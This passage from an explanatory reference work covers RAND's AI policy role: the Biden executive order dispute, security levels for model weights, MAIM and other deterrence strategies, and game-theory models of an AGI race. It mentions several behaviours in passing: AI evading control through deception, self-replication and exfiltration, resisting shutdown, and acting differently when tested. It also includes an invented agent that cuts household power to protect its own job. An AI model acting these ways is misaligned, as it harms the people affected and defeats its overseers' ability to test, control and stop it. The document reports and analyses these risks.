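### The dispute over Biden's executive order

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped write the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on October 30. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny, which the committee published the following September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz's account of the article, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, and Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had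 provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

These two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because an initial recommendation can be a written draft. They differ on how much of RAND's wording remained.

Cruz also called the order a plan to control what Americans could see and share, and said it protected established AI companies with ties to RAND. He wrote that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board. Matheny had in fact left the trust in December 2023, according to Anthropic, but he was a member when Biden signed the order. That was a conflict of interest for someone advising on rules for Anthropic, whether or not it changed the advice.

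Cruz's best evidence was a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 19, 2023, six weeks before the White House order. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, gave the subcommittee six recommendations. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists the director of CSET and Gregory Allen, who had written the 2017 Harvard study with Chan, among the other witnesses. Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but the order's text supports a weaker claim.

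| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who runs very large jobs on them | Owners report clusters above a computing threshold; cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must guard them against theft | Developers above the same threshold report how they guard them |
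| Independent assessors test these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report their test results; no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbor in which companies and agencies share safety problems | No close counterpart |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA must check their customers | A framework that encourages them to do so |
| Sellers must screen DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same framework, with no set length |

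The two texts match exactly on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. No company had trained a model that large at the time, so the number was a choice that two groups would be unlikely to make separately. But the testimony doesn't show who chose it. The White House was probably well into its drafting by mid-September, and Alstott may have been repeating a figure that officials had already settled on with RAND's help. Politico's report of written drafts is better evidence of influence than any resemblance between the two texts.

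Some version of these provisions would probably have appeared without RAND. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models and protect the weights. RAND seems to have specified more precisely which models and computers to cover, and to have added the rules on synthetic DNA.

The security frame also gave the order its legal force, since Biden had no new law from Congress. The Commerce Department could demand reports under the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defense, and the rules on cloud companies relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking. A president who described powerful AI as a product safety problem would have had a harder time finding a statute.

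Part of the order did concern AI that acts against its users: it covered models that could evade human control through deception, and it asked companies for test results on whether a model could replicate itself. Neither is among Alstott's six recommendations. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, later described the evasion of human control as still speculative.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but some of its tasks returned in 2026 in his Executive Order 14409, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order expands government oversight of the most capable models for national security purposes, but participation is voluntary. Fortune (2026) had reported in May, after an uproar over Anthropic's Mythos model, that officials were justifying renewed testing less by citing existential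 danger than by citing cyberwarfare, infrastructure and competition between states. An administration that had opposed AI regulation thus revived part of the Biden program, which suggests that the security argument can survive a change of party better than the other arguments.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

RAND's most widely used work on AI is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report about the theft of trained models. It was written by Sella Nevo, Alstott and four others, funded by "gifts from RAND supporters," and published in May 2024. Training a leading model took an enormous amount of computing, data and skill, but a thief who copied the finished weights would need none of that. Running the stolen model would cost well under a cent for every hundred words, and the thief could ignore the developer's restrictions.

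The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and armed break-ins. One tool, a $180 USB cable, can give an intruder full control of a computer. With help from experts, the researchers scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. They then assigned each defense to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could realistically use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods were probably beyond everyone except state hackers, so the defenses against those belong in the top two levels.

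| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
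| SL4 | The routine operations of leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, with supervision for everyone who enters; eight layers |

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some also wanted to give no more than a few dozen employees access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary and infeasible. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

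In 2023, before RAND's final report came out, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety policies that called for stronger protection of more dangerous models. Those policies did not specify what that protection should be, and RAND offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, used RAND's levels by name to recommend security for models with particular dangerous abilities. Drafts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also referred to RAND's SL3. A speaker at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, assumed most of the audience had already read RAND's report. In 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements for the top level and credited RAND with the term.

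RAND's security levels have spread as a shared vocabulary, much as "first strike" and "second strike" did. Officials can use them to ask a company which attackers it can stop, and can more easily notice a vague answer. But the spread of these terms is only weak evidence that any company has become harder to steal from. RAND wrote that the levels were neither a complete standard nor a system for checking compliance.

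Better protection against theft does not make a model's aims safer. Every attacker in RAND's scheme is a person or an organization. If the agent in the invented January blackout had cut off power to homes to keep its own computing job running, it would have used access its owner had given it. The homes would have lost heat even if the developer had fully met SL5.

Some of the defenses would still help with loss of control. A limit on how fast data can leave a building would slow a model that tried to copy itself out, just as it would slow a spy. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action would restrain an AI agent working inside the company. These defenses address one way people could lose control, and they help only if the company applies them to its own software as well as its staff.

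Theft also matters to people who worry mainly about misalignment. A cautious developer might spend a year making a model safe while a thief runs an earlier copy without those precautions. RAND thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for help with the report. It also thanked Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who held senior posts at the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. This suggests contact between RAND and the British institute, though advising on a report is a much looser tie than RAND's partnership with METR.

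Stronger security may also hinder safety research. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the five security levels from model weights to the techniques behind them, which a researcher can give away in a short conversation. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. They acknowledge that these measures would greatly restrict ordinary research. The measures could easily restrict outside safety researchers most, since they depend on companies to tell them how a model was made.

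### RAND's position in the 1950s and now

The Air Force paid for the bomber-base study by Wohlstetter's team, and it also owned the bombers and could move them. Donors paid for RAND's report on securing AI model weights, but the companies would have to carry out its advice. Officials could at most encourage or require them to do so. RAND is now freer to choose its AI topics, but nobody who pays for the work has both a reason and the power to act on it.

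RAND's access to secrets has also changed. The Air Force used to give RAND's analysts operational data that outsiders could not get. RAND's federal centers still receive classified information, but companies hold many of the secrets that matter for AI. Of the 32 experts that Nevo and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies and 4 more had previously done so. Interviewing them was a sensible way to learn how such companies operate, but it meant that the companies supplied much of the evidence about their own weaknesses, and RAND could not order them to reveal more.

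In the 1950s RAND could hire economists, engineers and mathematicians who understood the problem at least as well as the officers they advised. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told the Senate that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in the private sector. RAND's partnership with METR is partly a response to this concentration. Its AI center is also trying to build "AI analysts" that would do its research "at machine speed and scale." If these run on commercial models, RAND's analysis will depend on companies it studies.

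RAND also has many more rivals now. In the early 1950s, few civilian bodies could have told the Air Force what a different set of bases would cost. Today Congress can hear about AI from CSET, CNAS, newer think tanks and the companies' policy staff. RAND's advice has less influence as a result, but someone is more likely to catch its mistakes.

The biggest difference is who controls the technology. The government owned every American nuclear weapon, so Kennedy could order coded locks for those in Europe. Private companies control their AI systems, and Biden could only order them to describe the security measures they had chosen. When Matheny told the Senate why AI was hard for security agencies to handle, his first reason was that commercial firms drive the technology and often work outside the government's security arrangements. Private control can also help RAND gain influence faster. A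 company can adopt RAND's security levels within months, without a defense secretary's speech or a new war plan, though it can drop them just as quickly.

### Did donors change the institutions, or the institutions the donors' concerns?

One account of these years is that philanthropists brought concerns about misaligned AI to institutions that would otherwise have ignored them. The source and timing of RAND's funding support this account. Several of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND came from its program on potential risks from advanced AI. In December 2023, eight months after the first of these gifts, RAND started an initiative on how the government should respond to AGI. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* introduced the initiative to the public. By 2025 RAND was publishing on loss of control over AI. RAND didn't need a senior Air Force leader to request any of this work, and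 in 2023 one probably would not have.

Matheny took the dangers of advanced AI seriously before donors supported his work, as the study he commissioned at IARPA shows. Open Philanthropy said it made its gifts because of his record. The donors therefore seem to have influenced RAND by enabling him to hire people and choose topics, rather than by persuading him of the dangers. RAND would very likely have done less on advanced AI without their money.

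The opposite account is that defense institutions turned a concern about misaligned machines into a kind of problem they already knew, in which people such as thieves or terrorists cause the harm. Much of RAND's work fits this account. In his Senate testimony in March 2023, Matheny named three grave dangers: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons. All three involve people who mean harm. Only one of his eight recommendations dealt directly with systems that misbehave, and it grouped "accidents or adversaries" together. RAND lists security, biotechnology, computing power and energy among its AI center's research areas, but no area is named for alignment or loss of control. Matheny also spent part of the October 2023 gift on a center for research on China.

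Still, a list of research areas is a crude measure, because loss-of-control work can be listed under security or policy. Alstott's testimony also warned of "unsafe and unanticipated behaviors" in models already on the market, and he wanted the government to be able to hold back a model that failed its tests. The White House left out that power, which would have applied to misaligned models as well as dangerous tools.

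RAND's donors had their own interest in misuse. Open Philanthropy had a separate program on biosecurity, which gave RAND $14 million, more than any of its technology gifts. Open Philanthropy kept giving after it could see how Matheny was using the money, and Karnofsky helped with a report that dealt only with model theft. If the concern about misalignment narrowed as RAND took it up, the donors helped narrow it, perhaps because they thought officials would act sooner on the risk of a stolen model than on the risk of a misaligned one.

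## What happens when nuclear strategy is applied to advanced AI?

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five problems that AGI might create for American national security. Mitre, who runs RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, presented the list to a Senate subcommittee the next month. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

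His first problem was a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back. The second was a broad shift in power toward the countries that adopted AGI best, whether or not they invented it. The third was an AGI that helped amateurs make dangerous weapons. The fourth was "artificial entities", meaning AI systems that act independently, perhaps against their designers' intentions, and resist being turned off. The fifth was instability, in which countries racing toward AGI misjudge one another and start a war.

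Only the fourth problem could arise in a world with a single country and no criminals. The first and third require someone who intends harm, and the second and fifth require rivals. In the fifth, neither rival has to want a war, so it resembles the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

In a recorded version of the testimony, Mitre advised the government to learn the technology, look for military uses of it, and prepare for contingencies. His first example was loss of control. He also wanted officials to look for possible paths to a wonder weapon. An agency that followed this advice would seek a decisive weapon in AI systems while also preparing for the possibility of losing control of them.

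Other scholars doubted that the wonder weapon was likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views about what makes AGI dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, or keep key systems off any network. He worries more about individuals and small groups who use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction.

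Miles Brundage thinks the race itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. His argument connects the fifth problem to the fourth, since a country that hurries because it fears a rival is more likely to build a system it cannot control. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. She expects the period before AGI arrives to be the most dangerous, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have come, so a faster and more open race might be safer.

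### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known attempt to turn nuclear deterrence into a policy for AI came from outside RAND. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had led the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which sold data and software to the Pentagon. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

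They argue that a country with the only superintelligence would put its rivals in danger whether or not it kept control of the system. If it kept control, it could dominate them, because it might be as overwhelming to them "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". If it lost control, the system could threaten everyone.

They conclude that any great power would try to disable the threatening project rather than wait. Spies could watch the project, insiders or hackers could quietly spoil a training run, and a more desperate government could attack openly. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarizes the more forceful options as cyberattacks on foreign data centers and physical strikes on the computers or their power supply.

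The last step is deterrence, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck any attempt at a monopoly on superintelligence has less reason to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation between AI powers and that governments should make it safer. For example, governments could tell one another in advance which kinds of project would provoke which response, and put large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. MAIM is one of three parts of their strategy, along with keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and staying competitive in AI.

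This was a change of emphasis for Schmidt. In 2021 his commission had urged the United States to stay ahead of China, but four years later he warned that an all-out attempt to get ahead would invite sabotage.

MAIM also addresses loss of control, by treating a rival's possible accident as a reason to attack the rival. The threat of attack could restrain a reckless government, since foreign spies might notice a danger that its own officials preferred to ignore. But it would do nothing about a misaligned model that looked ordinary from outside, or one that a company had already released. Sabotage could also cause the accident it was meant to prevent, if hackers damaged part of a model's safety training and the developer didn't notice.

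*AI 2040*, a later scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a similar threat to support a planned delay. In the scenario, which its writers recommend, the world puts off superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, and deliberately accepts "mutually assured compute destruction". MAIM instead relies on each government's fear of the others to set the pace of AI development.

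### RAND's objections

Three RAND strategists, Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, soon published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (March 13, 2025). Mazarr later restated their objections in his own essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

They argued that the threat was not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would also struggle to know when to attack, because intelligence about the other's progress would be unreliable and no clear threshold separates an acceptable AI project from an intolerable one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar case.

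Even a believable threat might not slow anyone down. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use it to block the attack, so the threat gives countries a reason to hurry. Both governments would also watch each other's laboratories with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the logic of MAD backward. The Cold War balance rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike to keep the peace. Under MAD, a superpower could build as many weapons as it liked and faced destruction only if it attacked, but under MAIM it faces attack for building advanced AI.

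Of these objections, the missing threshold seems the most damaging to MAIM. Kennedy could see a Soviet missile site in a photograph, but a data center looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or running a chatbot. The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker, because MAIM does not require an attacker to destroy all of a rival's computers. Spoiling one crucial training run might be enough to delay the project.

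The first and last objections are also in tension, since a threat that nobody believes should not put anyone on a hair trigger. Both could still be true at different times, because leaders might dismiss the threat in calm periods, and so not be deterred, then believe it in a crisis, when it would do the most harm.

RAND's work on computer security creates another difficulty for MAIM. The measures RAND recommends at its top security levels to prevent the theft of model weights would also make sabotage harder. A company that adopted them would weaken the mutual vulnerability MAIM depends on, and rivals would have to choose between open attack and doing nothing.

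### Riding out the transition

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single breakthrough gives one country lasting dominance. He therefore wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would support this promise with better intelligence gathering, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all a society that can withstand many kinds of AI-related harm.

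Much of Mazarr's argument depends on his forecast that AI will advance in small steps. If AI systems took over most AI research and sped it up, those steps could come close enough together to look like one large one. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold would change matters, and that leaders might act rashly if they merely believed there was one.

Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AGI project into three groups in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. A country can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something, such as shared technology, that makes peace more attractive. The threat of retaliation is a doubtful deterrent because a government may never learn who sabotaged its computers.

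The plan he published the next year, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), relies mainly on protection. The title comes from nuclear planning, where a force "rides out" an attack if enough of it survives to respond. Frelinger and Mueller reject both winning the race to AGI and slowing it down as goals for their strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled forces a rival builds. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster during the transition and leave American leaders with choices after it.

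Rideout resembles Wohlstetter's approach to basing bombers. Frelinger and Mueller intend it to work whatever course AGI takes, much as Wohlstetter's team wanted protection that did not depend on the size of the Soviet stockpile. Some of its measures would also help with failures that no adversary caused. For example, a hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better prepared whether a foreign army or a faulty AI model disables them.

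The comparison with bombers fails on control. A bomber that survives an attack is useful because its commander still controls it, but an AI system that survives might not stay under its operators' control. Mazarr's proposals for protecting AI include hiding it, dispersing it, and adding spare capacity. Each makes an AI system harder for an enemy to destroy, but potentially also harder for its own operators to shut down. A misaligned model running on that infrastructure would benefit from the protection. Airborne alert involved a similar tradeoff between surviving an attack and avoiding an accident. Planners could ease the tradeoff for AI by building shutdown controls into the protected sites, but a spy who gained access to those controls could use them too.

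### Seven strategies and five unknowns

By 2026, RAND's researchers thought strategy had to deal with AI systems themselves as well as foreign governments. In November 2025, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) set out six model strategies and a few steps worth taking under any of them. The following March, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argued that people could enjoy the benefits of AI only if they could live alongside AI systems without losing meaningful control of their own affairs, and if countries kept relations stable enough to bring that about.

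Both conditions reappear in the "Freedom of Action" strategy that RAND published in September. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 473* that RAND concluded too much about the path to superintelligence is unknown for the United States to commit to one plan, and that the country should spend money now to keep several plans possible.

RAND recommends four kinds of investment. The first is AI safety and tools that help people keep control of their own affairs. The second is ways to assess what the most advanced AI systems can do, at home and abroad, and to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. The third is an overhaul of the government's security agencies for AI, and the fourth is help for citizens, companies and officials in responding to a crisis. These investments are meant to let the country choose among seven strategies.

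| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programs |
| Coexistence | Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with other countries, including China, sharing computing power and monitoring one another |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, gradual release, outside testing and incident reports, and get ready to recover from AI incidents |
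| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt, which others can verify, above set limits |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign programs, destroying them if necessary |
| Denial | Continuity of society | If everything else has failed, set up scattered, self-sufficient settlements protected against AI |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Trust markets, competition and quick improvement to make AI safe |

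RAND's Deterrence strategy goes further than MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues would let the United States keep competing while it threatened any rival that tried to gain a monopoly. Under RAND's strategy, the United States would first halt its own AI development. This would make its demand on other countries look less self-serving, but it would also give up the lead that the Dominance strategy depends on.

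The choice among the seven turns on five uncertainties.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to be worth the risk? | Buy time, build defenses, invest in resilience | The case for acceleration is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI live together stably? | Building and deploying it looks better | Restrain it, suppress it, or protect people some other way |
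| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Only coercion can hold development back |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense, if the United States can keep the lead | No country can use AI to dictate terms to the rest |
| Can a government suppress other AI programs? | Deterrence becomes possible | Countries can press on with dangerous work even if others stop |

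The first two questions would matter even if the United States had no rivals, because they concern what AI systems will do and whether people can live with them. The 2025 list confined such questions to the fourth problem, but RAND now treats how dangerous AI is as a factor in the whole strategy, including the strategy toward China.

Suppose danger is close, countries cannot agree to hold back, and nobody can suppress a rival's program. Moratorium and Deterrence are then unavailable, and Acceleration looks reckless. Preparedness is the most plausible remaining strategy, with the settlements as fallbacks. If countries could agree, the same danger would favor a moratorium or perhaps co-development.

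Keeping options open has limits because pursuing some options rules out others. Efforts to suppress Chinese programs would make China less likely to help build a shared system. A moratorium needs reliable ways to check compliance before anyone signs it, which is presumably why RAND wants to develop them now. Waiting is also a choice, because companies continue to build more capable models in the meantime. Clark thinks current American policy mostly amounts to Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. As an Anthropic founder, he has commercial and political interests in the subject, but he is criticizing a policy that leaves companies like his largely unrestricted.

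### Whose safety counts?

CNAS took a more traditional approach to loss of control, asking how it would affect the balance of power. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists five ways AGI could change the competition between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, effects on domestic politics, and large-scale misalignment or loss of control.

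CNAS does not assume that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world, because that country would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. The analysis divides the rivalry between two countries into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it. The boundaries between these phases may be unclear if nobody can tell exactly when AGI has arrived.

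Including misalignment among the five gives officials who care mostly about China a reason to care about misalignment too. But the nine recommendations in the summary focus heavily on the rivalry with China. They include an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. They also include diplomatic channels with China and better tracking of the most capable models, which could help with misalignment, but none of the nine is mainly about making an American model safer. Stealing a Chinese AGI would also be risky on CNAS's own account of the dangers, because American agencies would be running a system whose training they had not seen and whose aims they could not easily check.

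National advantage and human survival can also require different actions. RAND's September strategy aims at both. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), a RAND paper published two months earlier, addresses what leaders should do when the two conflict. It uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative reasons, which depend on who someone is, and agent-neutral reasons, which apply to everyone. For example, a parent has a special, agent-relative reason to feed her own child, while anybody has an agent-neutral reason to reduce suffering. A president has agent-relative duties to protect Americans, but powerful AI also creates agent-neutral duties to prevent grave harm to people anywhere.

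Cibralic argues that leaders should first rule out some strategies because of their catastrophic and irreversible risks, and only then choose among the rest according to the national interest. She rejects weighing such risks against the national interest, an approach under which a large enough gain for Americans could justify some risk of a worldwide catastrophe.

The nuclear program used a similar rule for its bombs. At least on paper, Walske's 1968 standard did not let designers accept a higher chance of accidental detonation in return for a more powerful weapon. Of RAND's seven strategies, Cibralic's rule could exclude Acceleration if danger were close, and Deterrence if strikes on foreign data centers might start a nuclear war. The rule therefore does not automatically favor those who worry most about AI.

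The main difficulty is that every available strategy may carry some risk of catastrophe. A rule that allowed no such risk would leave a president with no options, so someone has to set a limit. But nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence as engineers can measure the failure rate of a switch. Cibralic's rule is still useful without an exact number, because a strategist must justify the risk to everyone separately from any American gain, which could obscure that risk in a general calculation.

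### Putting accidents into the game

RAND's analysts used game theory in the 1950s to study how nuclear rivals might behave, and their successors have applied it to AGI. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but if both are selfish, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. It assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI and gain more than the other, and that both have the same information about the dangers. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to hurry. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow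 down becomes more stable. Because one country always develops AGI in the model, it does not cover the case in which both refrain from building it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the one-round version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and first strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse.

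Repeated rounds give players less reason to cooperate in a race that one side might win outright than in the textbook version of the game. In the textbook version, a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next, but a race may have no later round in which to punish the winner. In the last version of his model, Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

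A simpler game, invented for this reference along with its payoffs, shows how much can depend on that addition. Two countries each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country that races also creates a risk of an AI accident that would harm both countries equally. This adds *x* to each country's expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage.

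If the rival holds back, a country gets 4 − *x* by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 − 2*x* by racing and 1 − *x* by holding back. In both cases, racing is better by 1 − *x*. A country should therefore race if *x* is below 1 and hold back if *x* is above 1, whatever it expects the rival to do.

| | *x* = 0 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
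| One races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3.5 for the racer, 0.5 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −0.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | −1 each |
| Better choice for each country | Race | Race | Hold back |

An analyst who leaves out accidents implicitly sets *x* to 0 and will advise a country to race. The advice is the same with *x* at 0.5, although both countries now end up with 1 when they could have had 3. With *x* at 1.5, the advice is wrong, because each country would hold back out of self-interest, even without a treaty or the threat of sabotage. The rival is the same in all three columns, so a strategist could study China carefully and still recommend the wrong policy.

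But governments act on what they believe about *x*. Suppose the true value is 1.5 but both governments think it is 0.5. Both race, and each ends up with −1. If only one government makes this mistake, it races alone and gets 2.5, while its cautious rival gets −0.5. The rival would do worse by joining in, because a second racer would add to the danger and leave it with −1. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens therefore has reason to share convincing evidence about accidents with a rival.

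Partial progress on safety can also leave both countries worse off in this game. If engineers reduced *x* from 1.5 to 0.5, both countries would start racing, and each would get 1 instead of 3. In a more elaborate model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes in her review of the nuclear analogy, investment in safety can also raise the overall risk by encouraging countries to deploy less mature systems sooner. Neither model is an argument against safety research, since a government may race whatever the risk, but both suggest that such research works best alongside some agreement on how to use the results.

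The game omits companies, third countries and later rounds, and its threshold of 1 comes from invented payoffs. It is meant to show which number an analyst has to estimate before the rest of the calculation is meaningful.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson of RAND (2026) argues that accidents should count as part of competition, because countries are competing over the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on Perrow's normal accidents theory. In RAND's summary of his findings, even a modest advantage in managing risk could let a country that was slower to develop advanced AI pull ahead later. An official who cares only about beating China could accept this argument, much as officers in 2021 could accept the case for reliable weapons. The argument is weakest for the worst accidents, because a catastrophe that ruined every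 country would give none of them an advantage.

### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Much of this work borrows from nuclear history, and Hatz has examined what such borrowing achieves. The 43 works she examines fall into four groups. The first studies the years around 1945, when scientists and governments first tried to control the atomic bomb. The second borrows ideas about deterrence and arms races, the third looks for models for international institutions, and the fourth draws on how governments regulate nuclear power.

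She finds three uses for the analogy that do not depend on AI closely resembling a nuclear weapon. One is to supply concepts that analysts can adjust, as Hendrycks and colleagues adjusted MAD. Mazarr's reply supports her point, since he used the same Cold War theory to explain precisely where MAIM departs from it.

Scholars also draw warnings from the analogy. Toby Ord, one of the scholars she reviews, studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because even wartime secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind to give developers time for it. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it seemed to preserve the American lead. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author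 of RAND's March 2026 paper, concludes from this that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. Any plan that combines American dominance with Chinese restraint faces this problem.

Allen and Chan also cited the postwar proposals for international control of the atomic bomb. Those proposals make it harder to dismiss RAND's co-development and moratorium strategies as unthinkable.

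The analogy is least reliable when analysts copy a particular institution or control. Inspectors can look for radioactive uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Chips are a better target, and several of the works propose controlling them as governments control nuclear materials. But chips give off no radiation, and controlling them achieves much less once somebody releases the weights of a model trained on them. No AI disaster has yet produced the broad agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that the comparison draws too much attention to weapons and too little to AI's economic value.

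Hatz's favorable verdict calls for some caution because she included only works that used nuclear history to learn something about AI, so nearly everyone in her sample already thought the exercise worthwhile. Her review shows that scholars can use the analogy in interesting ways, but not whether officials who think in nuclear terms make better decisions about AI.

The most useful nuclear precedents for AI failures without an adversary may come from power stations. Hatz describes the studies that draw on these precedents as fairly new and rather optimistic. Reactor operators must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit, outside inspectors check their work, and accidents and near misses go into a reporting system so that others can learn from them. Scholars have proposed versions of all these measures for AI, along with rules on who pays after a disaster.

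RAND's strategists have drawn much more on deterrence than on reactor safety, which is understandable given their training and subject. But neither field has faced the hardest part of the problem, which is that an AI system may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Reactor regulators can trust their tests because a reactor behaves the same whether or not inspectors are watching.

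## How do security planners handle an AI failure with no adversary?

In the spring of 2025, RAND began asking small groups of officials and analysts to manage a fictional crisis in which uncontrolled AI agents attack the United States. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. They give some direct evidence of how national security professionals respond when a threat turns out to have no enemy behind it.

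### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

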